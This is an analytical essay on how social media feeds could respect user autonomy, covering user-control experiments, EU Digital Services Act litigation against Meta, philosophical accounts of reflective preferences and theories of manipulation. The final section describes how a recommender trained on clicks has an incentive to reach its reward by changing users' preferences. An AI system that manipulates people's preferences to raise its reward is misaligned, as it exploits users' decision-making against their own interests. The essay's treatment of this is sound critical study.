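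Jahanbakhsh and colleagues went further and let people control the ranking. In a first experiment, they reordered 141 participants' own X feeds by a value that each person had rated highly in a questionnaire. When shown both versions side by side, participants correctly picked the feed with more of that value 76 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the ranking themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their own feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who moved several. The changes were therefore noticeable, but users who moved several sliders would often have struggled to tell whether the feed matched their settings. The experiments mainly measured recognition and effort, so they do not show whether people would prefer these feeds in daily use.

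Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse and 0 no relation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues infer that current algorithms "do not reflect the values that users want to see". This result alone doesn't support that inference, because a random shuffle would also average about zero. Their score also ignores a post's topic, quality and author, so the order it produces would probably differ from almost any ordinary ranking.

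Kim and colleagues found a stronger disagreement between the feeds people want and a feed ranked by engagement. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, each of whom arranged news posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total Facebook engagement, using an overlap measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement ranking less than randomly generated feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01, effect size 0.67 standard deviations). Participants tended to put trustworthy sources first, while the engagement ranking put those sources lower.

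The result is striking, but its scope is narrow. Kim and colleagues deliberately interviewed only people who said, before or after using a mock feed, that they wanted little low-quality news but engaged with it in the feed. They left out four people who showed no such gap. Each participant chose one of three fictional users (an activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and designed a feed for that person rather than for themselves. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas a real platform would have predicted what each user was likely to click.

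### Idealised wishes and the wording of the question

When asked what they want, people may describe the reader they would like to be. In Kim and colleagues' survey, participants had one minute to react to eight posts as they would on social media. In a separate task, they divided ten coins among similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. A critic can say that the coins measure good intentions, and that a platform that ranked posts by them would show people worthy articles they would skip.

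One reply is that people often give instructions in order to act on their good intentions. Someone who signs up for an evening class hasn't misreported her preferences just because she would rather stay at home when the evening comes. A platform can also include both kinds of evidence in the score, as CTRL-Rec does, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users set the balance between them. A user who finds her feed too serious could then reduce the weight on her request instead of abandoning it. Another approach is to improve the instruction before acting on it, as a system called Compass does by prompting users to reflect first.

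A harder problem is that people's answers depend on the question. Kim and colleagues' participants built feeds that mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did, while the feeds that Milli and colleagues derived from individual ratings had fewer posts from the other side. The samples and posts differed, but so did the questions. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted more tweets like the one shown, while Kim and colleagues asked them to design a feed for a fictional user and explain their reasons aloud to a researcher. The users were fictional partly so that participants would feel less need to make themselves look good, but people explaining what somebody else ought to read still have strong reason to favour accuracy and balance.

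Even clear answers from users can leave much of the ranking undecided. Milli and colleagues let participants answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets tied. Breaking the ties at random produced the feed described above. When they instead ranked tied tweets higher if they were less hostile towards the other side, hostile tweets became much rarer and exposure to the participant's own side no longer rose. Both feeds fitted the answers equally well, so the politically important difference between them came from a tie-breaking rule that no user had chosen.

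A platform also cannot safely treat people's answers to one question as answers to another. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' second experiment, the correlation between people's slider settings and their personal values, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.39. Someone may care deeply about tradition but not want to read about it at a particular moment.

Requests in ordinary language avoid some of this because the user frames the question as well as the answer, but they leave more to interpretation. When somebody asks for "respectful" posts, what she sees depends on how a language model interprets the word, and she may have no easy way to discover that its interpretation differs from hers. One Letterboxd participant began with a detailed request, then decided she didn't "want to just be given exactly what I want" and made it vaguer. She was partly asking to be surprised, so the system had to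 use discretion to follow her request.

### Whether people use the controls

A platform that follows users' instructions will still rank most feeds by something else if hardly anyone gives any. The evidence on use is thin but consistent. Besides the low use that Cunningham and colleagues reported, Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that controls such as "See less often" buttons often do not work even when people use them. Kim and colleagues add that users often have a limited understanding of how their actions affect the feed. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how often users change their recommender settings, give explicit feedback or switch to a feed without profiling, so the main enforcer of Europe's platform rules evidently lacked good figures.

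Custom feeds give users more control than buttons do. Bluesky, a social network, lets users subscribe to feeds with different algorithms, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let them build their own. The existence of these feeds and tools shows that some people want this much control, but not how many. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which people built Bluesky feeds with the help of a language model. The study recommended letting users make small changes while they read instead of treating feed-building as a separate task.

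Low use of a control may mean that people are content, that they have learned the button does nothing, or that the platform hid the control or kept undoing it. Better design can test these explanations, and the Letterboxd study suggests that a text box can make preferences much easier to express. But more options are not always better. Some participants who could move all 19 value sliders complained that there were too many, while some who were limited to a few said they needed more. The two groups' average ratings of effort did not differ significantly.

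A platform can also improve the default feed for people who never change their settings by adding predicted survey answers to the ranking score. The feed will then reflect what similar users say they want, and anyone who disagrees can still change the settings. This seems the most practical answer to low use of the settings, but it partly gives up the idea of respecting what users ask for, because the model predicts what a user might have asked for without her having asked.

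A control can matter even to people who never use it, because it gives them a way out if the default ranking gets worse. The right to change doctors matters for the same reason. This is a good reason to require controls that work, but it doesn't determine how to rank the feeds of people who don't use them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts part of this conception into law. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several options, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranked items appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at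 least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

Together these articles give users the right to learn roughly how the ranking works and to opt out of the personalised version. They do not require a platform to offer value sliders, act on survey answers or accept requests in ordinary language. A chronological feed satisfies Article 38 even if it matches what the user would ask for no better than the personalised feed does, and the Twitter audit suggests that for many people it would match slightly worse.

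In 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram presented this choice. Both apps had a feed without profiling, but the option was hard to find in several places, and the apps returned users to the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session or moved between sections. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. As Fabbri recounts, the court rejected the idea that moving to another section "constitutes a deliberate choice to undo that selection". It reasoned that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) reports that the court also found a prohibited "dark pattern" under Article 25 of the Act, which bans deceptive or manipulative design.

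The court treated a user's selection of a non-profiled feed as an instruction that stands until she deliberately withdraws it, whereas a system that ranks by behaviour might treat her return to the profiled feed as a change of mind. The ruling also weakens any inference that people don't want a setting because few use it, since a setting that resets itself will look unpopular even if people keep choosing it.

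The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices across sections and sessions, and to make the option directly accessible where it was not. The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. A later decision suspended enforcement until the end of 2025, and Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4 per cent of users, who had to wait until mid-March.

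The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had by then dropped its challenge to the finding of a breach, saying it would contest it in full proceedings, so the appeal was mainly about urgency and penalties. The judges rejected a complaint that Instagram's small downward arrow did not signal a menu of feeds clearly enough. They did not consider another complaint, that switching to the feed without profiling removed useful functions, because Bits of Freedom had made no claim based on it. A platform could therefore comply with these orders and still make the alternative feed less convenient.

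Checking Meta's compliance took months, partly because Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different versions to different users. On 26 August 2026, Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") that Meta appeared to be following all of the orders. The two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time.

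Articles 27 and 38 are in force throughout the EU, but the orders against Meta cover only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri noted at the end of July 2026 that the Commission had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3). The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published in the official gazette (Officiële bekendmakingen), that the ruling did not create a stricter national standard and that the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri expects a ruling for Bits of Freedom to influence how other countries apply the two articles, while a ruling for Meta could let it give Dutch users the same feed design as users elsewhere in the EU.

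## Respecting what users endorse on reflection

On the reflective conception, the ranking should serve what a user endorses after reflection, called her reflective preferences. Her clicks and requests are both evidence of these preferences, but neither is conclusive, because a request can be as hasty as a click. For example, someone who has just lost an argument online might ask for more posts that mock the other side, and an hour later wish she had never wanted them.

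This conception does not favour serious content as such. A nurse who watches cat videos after a night shift, and on reflection thinks they are a good way to unwind, has a reflective preference for them.

### Desires about desires

This conception is based on philosophical work that Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began in the 1970s. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains, they held that a decision deserves protection from interference if it stems from the person's own values and commitments.

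Frankfurt separates first-order desires, which are for things or activities, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and a wish not to have that craving is a second-order one. Frankfurt gives most weight to what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. On this account, she acts autonomously if she acts on a desire that she wants to act on.

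Frankfurt's best-known examples are drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want to act on the craving, so he acts against his own second-order volition when he takes the drug. A willing addict has the same craving and no objection to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a strict version of this kind of account implies that the willing addict governs himself even if he could not have resisted. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions and so does not mind which desire he acts on.

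Suppose three people each spend an hour on celebrity gossip. One is content to be a gossip fan, one despises the habit, and one has never thought about it. A system that ranks by viewing time treats them alike. Under the reflective conception, the system would show more gossip to the first person and less to the second. The conception gives no direct guidance about the third, and most people are probably in that position with most of what they watch.

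Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also requires people to reflect critically on their motives and identify with them, but adds certain procedural constraints on how they come to identify with them. In Frankfurt's account, the origin of a second-order desire does not matter, so a platform that followed him would need to know only whether a user endorses her viewing. A platform that followed Dworkin would also need to know how she came to endorse it.

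### What behaviour leaves out

Brown applies Frankfurt's distinction to social media feeds. He calls the match between first-order and second-order desires "volitional alignment" and treats it as one dimension of authenticity. His main example is a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The user might enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video might have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos waste his time. He might be watching because he hates it, or he might not be watching at all because his spouse has started talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds cannot distinguish these cases, and will probably recommend similar videos in all of them. Brown concludes that recommenders based on behaviour work against second-order desires by design.

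Interruptions by a spouse are about as likely during one video as another, so they should roughly average out over thousands of views. Guilty enjoyment is a bigger problem because, as in the two-selves model of scrolling, a longer record may not distinguish it from wholehearted enjoyment.

Behaviour outside the feed can reveal more about what users endorse. Brown cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Participants got no reward for using the limits, but 78 per cent set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Locking oneself out of an app is good evidence of a second-order desire to use it less, but it doesn't show which videos the person would rather have seen.

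Brown's other dimension of authenticity is self-understanding, which he thinks recommendations can help. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who learn about themselves from an algorithm's generalisations give up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that this argument applies only to pure deference, whereas House treated the recommendations as a reason to ask herself a question.

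The reply works for House, but users can easily misread what they see. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps getting posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. The system may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood, but Farah decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means in a given case, such as whether those users behave like her or live near her.

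Brown also wants users to have more control, but acknowledges that control can hinder discovery. If House had needed to request every playlist, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music. He proposes that the system disclose a pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more content of that kind. This would support both control and discovery, although a message about someone's apparent sexuality could do harm if the wrong person saw it.

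### Guilty pleasures and consent to change

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or about how they should change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, sort people's reactions to things into four types:

| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that reaction | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
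| Dislikes having that reaction | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A film that someone enjoys but wishes he didn't is a guilty pleasure. Exercise is a guilty hatred for someone who dislikes it but wishes he didn't. Ranking by behaviour promotes what people enjoy and drops what they dislike, whether or not they endorse those reactions, so a person who would like to acquire a taste for opera gets no help if he skips the first few arias.

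Ashton and Franklin point out that a person can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it, so it is not always a reason to show them less of it. They call wishes about one's future preferences "conative preferences", and give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to develop a taste for jazz through reading and listening, but object if a company instils the same taste to sell concert tickets.

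Ashton and Franklin conclude that preventing all influence on preferences would be a mistake, since users often welcome such influence. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, they propose that it ask for her consent beforehand. Film classification is a partial precedent, because it warns viewers about a film's content but not its effect on them. The system could also show a user what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her confirm it or dismiss it as an anomaly.

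Showing people their inferred preferences seems practical. Getting their consent to each change is much harder, because the effect of a single video is rarely predictable and asking before every item would make a feed unusable. A platform might be able to get consent for larger patterns, for instance by telling a user that people who follow a certain kind of fitness account often become more preoccupied with their weight. Ashton and Franklin's paper is a short proposal without an experiment, and it leaves open how to combine meta-preferences with the rest of a ranking.

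### A model of enrichment and temptation

Anwar and colleagues offer a ranking rule for people whose choices differ from what they value. Their model assigns each item two numbers for a given user. Enrichment, u, is the benefit she gets from consuming the item, and temptation, t, is its immediate pull. They leave open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else, so it can stand for what a user endorses on reflection.

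The user chooses one option at a time, and always takes the one with the highest choice score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)t

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and is lower for users who give in to temptation more easily. The user chooses among the recommended items and one outside option, which is whatever else she could be doing. The system's objective is the total enrichment of what she consumes, on or off the platform.

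In the following invented case, λ is 0.4 and the outside option is online gambling.

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation t | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Talk show | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Short clips | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Gambling (outside option) | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to gamble and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the talk show, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the talk show and the clips, she picks the clips and gets 2. Recommending the documentary, the most enriching item, gives the worst result of the three, below the 2 she would get from a system that ranked by predicted clicks. Adding an item can also do harm, as adding the clips does here, which could not happen if people always chose what was best for them.

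The right recommendation depends on what else she could do. Suppose she has an exam coming and her alternative is to revise, which has an enrichment of 12 and no temptation, so its choice score is 4.8. The platform should now recommend the documentary, because she will ignore it and revise, whereas she would watch the talk show instead of revising.

A platform will not usually know which alternative she has on a given evening. Anwar and colleagues prove that if it knows everything else, the best policy over any number of rounds is "locally greedy", which means recommending the available item with the highest expected enrichment in each round alone, counting what she gains if she goes elsewhere. If gambling and revision are equally likely, the documentary gives an average of 6.5 (half of 1 plus half of 12) and the talk show gives 6, so the platform does best to recommend the documentary, even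 though she will never watch it. Once the chance of gambling exceeds 6/11, or about 55 per cent, the platform should recommend the talk show instead.

Because the user always takes the option with the highest choice score, the proof can treat each slate as its highest-scoring item. It then compares the greedy policy with one that starts with a different item and is greedy afterwards. If the greedy policy would have recommended that item eventually, only the order changes and the total stays the same. Otherwise, the alternative uses a round on an item no better than the one it displaces. Delaying an item never increases the total, because the item's value stays the same until the user consumes it.

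Real viewing often doesn't meet that condition. In the model, the user never tires, so a tenth documentary is as enriching as a similar first one. Her tastes don't change with what she watches, and her choices have no randomness. Anwar and colleagues say their results apply better to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to X or Instagram, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

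### Estimating what people value from ratings and choices

The platform can't observe enrichment or temptation, so it has to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one, because rating involves more thought. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.8 in a user's ratings and 0.4 in her choices. The talk show then has a rating score of 0.8u + 0.2t = 5.8 and a choice score of 0.4u + 0.6t = 5.4. Only u = 6 and t = 5 satisfy both equations.

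But the platform does not know the weights either. If ratings reflected enrichment alone and choices gave it a weight of 0.5, an enrichment of 5.8 and a temptation of 5 would produce the same two scores. To narrow the possibilities, the method describes each user and item with short lists of numbers and searches for the values and weights that best fit everyone's ratings and choices together. The estimate of how much of a rating reflects temptation still depends heavily on the designer's assumptions.

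The platform also needs information about life outside it. Anwar and colleagues suggest learning the average enrichment of people's alternatives from brief surveys, and assume that the choice scores of those alternatives follow a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The expected enrichment from recommending item i is then

P × u(i) + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of the alternatives)

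where P, the chance that the user picks the item, is the share of the bell curve below the item's choice score. The formula assumes that an alternative's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score. This is an awkward assumption, since enrichment is one of the two ingredients of the choice score.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items over 50 rounds. It produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, whether it used the true values or estimates of them. As in the gambling example, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment when the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives.

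They also used a version of MovieLens with 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 users. MovieLens does not record which recommended films people saw and turned down, so the researchers had to invent this data. They took 25 ratings from each sampled user, treated each as a choice, and generated the list of films the user might have chosen from. If the rated film was outside their sample, they counted it as the outside option. They assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, estimated the remaining values, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing as if those estimates were true. Their method again beat ranking by ratings and by clicks.

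The result shows that the method can work with realistic patterns of taste. But the simulated viewers followed the same formula that the method used to predict them, so the result doesn't show that real viewers choose this way. A field test would have to ask people some time later whether they were glad of what they had watched.

### Prompting reflection inside the feed

Anwar and colleagues ask users to reflect only as much as a rating requires. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) try to prompt reflection while people scroll. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user creates a preference by naming a topic and marking it "See More" or "Avoid". If she watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, a notification may suggest marking video games "Avoid". When the system can't reliably determine whether a video fits an existing preference,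 it shows her a question and uses the answer to revise its description of what she wants. It also shows her periodic summaries of what she has watched.

Compass then removes videos from the feed that match an "Avoid" preference. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it finds suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's own algorithm recommends more of them. If that is not enough, it inserts videos directly. Reflective preferences therefore act here more like constraints than like weights in a score, banning some content and setting a minimum share for other content.

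In a field study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without the prompts. The comparison group could write the same kinds of preferences on a separate page, but the system steered their feed towards a "See More" preference only when they created the preference or pressed a button. Participants had up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Average per person | Compass | Comparison | p |
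|---|---|---|---|
| Refinements of a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% | 0.009 |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | 0.001 |
| Rounds of background steering | 21.5 | 5.9 | 0.002 |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | 0.032 |

The comparison group made only one refinement in total, and one member forgot that the system existed. A sample of 15 is enough to reveal differences this large, and the result fits the wider evidence that people neglect controls outside the feed. But Compass prompted users for refinements and the other version did not, so the difference mainly shows that people respond to prompts, and they may have reflected little when they did.

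The improvement in the feed is also hard to credit to reflection. Compass steered the feed automatically and almost four times as often, and its feeds matched people's preferences well from the start instead of improving as the refinements accumulated. To separate the effect of reflection from that of automatic steering, a study would need a third group with automatic steering but no prompts.

The watch-time figures are better evidence on whether people ask for worthy content and then skip it. The videos Compass users had asked for made up a larger share of their watch time than of their feed. But many of the preferences were for subjects like Beatles history or the Champions League, which people would hardly need willpower to watch. Barua and colleagues report that participants mostly wrote preferences about topics, and seldom about compulsive use or the pace and variety of the feed.

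There was no statistically significant difference in other measures, including how much "Avoid" content people saw, how purposefully they felt they scrolled and whether they thought their time was well spent. With so few people, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. The participants came from a university population, heard about the study through personal connections or word of mouth, were paid $80 each and used a computer instead of a phone. The study supports the claim that prompts inside a feed can keep people adjusting their preferences for ten days without making the system noticeably harder to use. It is unknown whether they would still answer the prompts after six months or would endorse the resulting feed.

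### The regress of higher desires

The best-known objection to Frankfurt's account is that it does not explain why second-order desires have authority. If a first-order desire is a person's own only because she endorses it, then the second-order desire by which she endorses it seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. If the second-order desire does not need endorsing, the account has not explained why the first-order one does.

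Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series with a "decisive commitment" to one of her desires. Gary Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that the notion was "terribly obscure" (Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). In his revised version, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it wholeheartedly, without reservation and with no reason to go on deliberating. She might still be wrong, as with any decision. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. In *Disputing Autonomy*, Anderson (2008) distinguishes this kind of structural answer from the procedural one given by Dworkin and others, in which an endorsement counts if the person reached it in the right way.

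Satisfaction is a risky test of what a recommender's users endorse, because an absorbing feed can keep restlessness from arising. A user in the middle of a two-hour session might count as satisfied simply because she has not had a moment to object. A platform using this test would have to apply it when she was away from the feed.

The regress is less of a problem for a ranking than for a theory of the self, because a designer needs only a reasonable point at which to stop asking. The designer could stop at preferences that a user confirms again a week later, when she can see clearly how they have changed her feed. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of higher levels, but observe that meta-preferences are generally more stable than preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what a passer-by wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

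Some people don't reach a settled view even after much reflection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that ambivalence is often inescapable for people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. If a user is torn between her family's religious culture and her friends' secular one, a system that pressed her to choose would misrepresent her, and it would do better to show her content from both.

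### Whether reflection deserves its authority

Even a settled second-order desire may not be a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that oppression or manipulation may shape someone's judgements about her everyday desires as much as the desires themselves, and that reflection is often rationalisation or self-deception. A teenager who has absorbed a cruel ideal of thinness may sincerely endorse her interest in dieting videos and feel that her appetite is the desire that isn't really hers.

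People can also be mistaken about what matters to them, even after reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but cannot recognise herself in doing so. Some philosophers think she could go against her considered judgement without defying anything very deep about herself.

Dworkin's procedural constraints are the natural reply to the worry about manipulation, as are the historical accounts that John Christman and others have developed, in which an endorsement counts only if the person came to it in an acceptable way. The difficulty is to say which influences are unacceptable without already relying on an idea of autonomy. (A recommender may itself have altered the preferences that the user later endorses, which raises the separate question of which self has authority over time.)

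The woman's case calls for the more modest claim that a reflective judgement can be good evidence of what a person wants without being infallible. When she reflects, she considers things that her clicks don't record, such as what else she could have done with the evening. If she says she values the news but is miserable whenever she reads it, a system should count the misery as evidence too and ask her again.

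### When the platform prompts the reflection

A platform that profits from viewing has a stake in what users endorse, and it decides when to ask, which patterns to mention and how to word the question. A notification that reads "You seem to love true crime. Shall we add it to your interests?" could turn an impulse into an endorsement with one tap, while the platform might never ask whether the user wants to spend less time on the app. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a more serious version of the problem. A system that had to obey users' meta-preferences could try to change those first, then change the preferences with the user's apparent permission, though they do not know how easy this would be.

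One remedy, which Brown discusses, is Francis Fukuyama's proposal for "middleware", independent services that would rank or filter a platform's content for users who chose them. Compass already works somewhat like this, since university researchers built it and it runs in the user's browser without YouTube's cooperation. An independent service would have less reason than the platform to favour long sessions, though the people running it might have their own opinions about what users ought to want.

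Platforms can also make their prompts easier to check by publishing the rules that trigger them and by suggesting reductions as readily as additions. In the Compass study, people added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed and wrote the rest on the separate page, so suggestions did not replace their own ideas. A company that benefits from particular answers might get a different result.

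### Paternalism

Critics could object that a system treats a user like a child if it withholds tempting clips so that she will watch a talk show. Anwar and colleagues reply that the system imposes only her own standard, and that every recommender has to serve either her impulsive self or her reflective one. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement, and predict that users would always choose the former.

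The prediction depends on the model's assumption that the self that signs up is the one that cares about enrichment. But a real person might join a video service because she wants something undemanding after work. The offer is a better answer to the charge than the prediction, because a user who has accepted the restriction can hardly complain that someone imposed it on her. The experiment with screen-time limits suggests that many people would accept the offer.

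The user's later choices still deserve respect. As the Stanford entry on personal autonomy points out, a person acts on her own authority even when she gives in to temptation against her better judgement. A platform should therefore let the user search for the clips and watch them. It has more freedom over what it recommends, but it should tell her what it is leaving out and let her turn the filter off.

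She also has a reason to be involved that doesn't depend on the quality of the result. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 (reproduced in notes from Pomona College) that a person exercises freedom of the will in "securing the conformity" of her will to her second-order volitions, and he contrasted this with a match that is "only a happy chance". A platform that silently estimated her enrichment values could give her a feed she would endorse, but she would have done nothing to bring it about. If she writes the preferences herself, corrects them and can withdraw them, the match is at least partly her own doing.

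## Keeping the ranking free of manipulation

A user can get what she wants from a feed and still object to how she came to want it. If autonomy means freedom from manipulation, a ranking respects it as long as it doesn't steer people by bypassing or exploiting their decision-making. This standard doesn't specify which videos are best for her, so a company might be able to meet it without knowing her deepest values. But people ordinarily think of manipulation as the work of someone with a plan, and there may be no such person behind a ranking.

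### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting weak points in how that person decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion, which offers her reasons to weigh, and coercion, which removes her acceptable options, both happen openly. Deception is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also exploit desires, emotions or biases, such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

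On this view, it matters that an influence is hidden because people can usually allow for influences they know about. A shopper who realises why the sweets are next to the till can take that into account, but one who doesn't is acting for reasons she can't recognise, perhaps towards goals she would reject.

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar (2022) deny that manipulation must be hidden. A guilt trip, for example, can seem manipulative even to someone who sees through it. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, and that an influence the target knows about becomes an ordinary part of her decision.

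This reply works poorly for feeds. Many people know that autoplay and endless video streams are there to keep them watching, and they keep watching anyway, as one would expect from the two-selves model of scrolling. If exploiting people's weaknesses is wrong, telling them about it does not make it acceptable.

It is also unclear what a user must be unaware of for a ranking to count as covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that she may not know how the system chooses items, how engineers trained it, or even that a system is operating. Nearly everyone is unaware of how the system was trained, so a strict test would count almost every feed as covert, while a lenient one would clear any platform that published a short explanation.

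### Influence that nobody intended

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes a fictional user, Alice, who opens a social media app and sees photographs of her friends at parties. She feels dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings, notices an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The feed's algorithm had learned that users like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs.

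Graff argues that it is hard to find anyone who intended this. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of them. Individual employees may have been unable to foresee the result. Attributing an intention to the algorithm relies on a very controversial claim about machine minds. Yet most accounts of manipulation require some intention or attitude. On Robert Noggle's influential account, for instance, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator accepts.

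Suppose Alice's friend Brandon happens to message her about the same concert while she is feeling insecure. Her decision to go is no better reasoned than before, but Brandon has not manipulated her, which is why the requirement is needed. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors propose a test that separates Brandon's message from the algorithm's ranking without referring to anyone's state of mind. Roughly, an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain effect helps explain why it occurred. Brandon would have sent the message anyway, but the algorithm put the photographs before the advertisement because that order produces clicks.

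Graff objects that usually nobody can explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. This is a bigger problem for judging a single post than for judging a ranking policy, because the quantity that engineers trained the policy to maximise is part of the explanation. Researchers can also simulate a world without the effect on users and check whether the trained policy would differ.

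Graff's own proposal is to stop looking for intentions. On his "autonomy risk view", online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares this to negligence. Someone who exposes people to asbestos has wronged them even if none of them becomes ill. Graff states two conditions of autonomy that a feed may undermine:

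1. A person must be able to act for considerations that really do count in favour of what she does.
2. Her decisions must cohere sufficiently with her wider commitments, projects and plans for her life.

False news threatens the first condition because a falsehood is no reason to do anything. Advertisements aimed at irrational fears threaten it too. Alice's case illustrates the second condition. She had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A concert is a good reason to go out, and one missed evening hardly matters, but a feed that plays on her insecurity night after night could keep her from the French she chose to learn. The platform might create that insecurity or merely detect it. In 2017, a leaked Facebook document described detecting in real time when teenagers felt "anxious" or "useless", though Facebook denied using this to target advertisements.

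This view makes it possible to hold a company responsible without proving intent. But it gives designers less guidance than a definition of manipulation would, because somebody has to decide which considerations are good reasons, and Graff offers warning signs instead of a clear test. To apply the second condition in detail, a platform would have to ask its users what they are committed to, as it would under the reflective conception. The view also assumes that people generally govern themselves better away from curated feeds. Graff supports this with examples and some suggestive research, but he does not measure the difference.

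### From intention to incentive

Computer scientists usually ask whether a system would earn more reward by influencing people, which they can study without deciding whether anyone intended it. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. It has nodes for the system's decisions, nodes for the rewards it is trained to maximise, and nodes for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. For a feed, two routes from today's slate to a reward are important:

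- today's slate → today's clicks → today's reward
- today's slate → tomorrow's preferences → tomorrow's clicks → tomorrow's reward

The system uses records of past clicks to choose the slate of recommendations, and the user's current preferences affect what they click today. The system can earn its reward in the ordinary way, by recommending things the user likes, or by changing the user's preferences.

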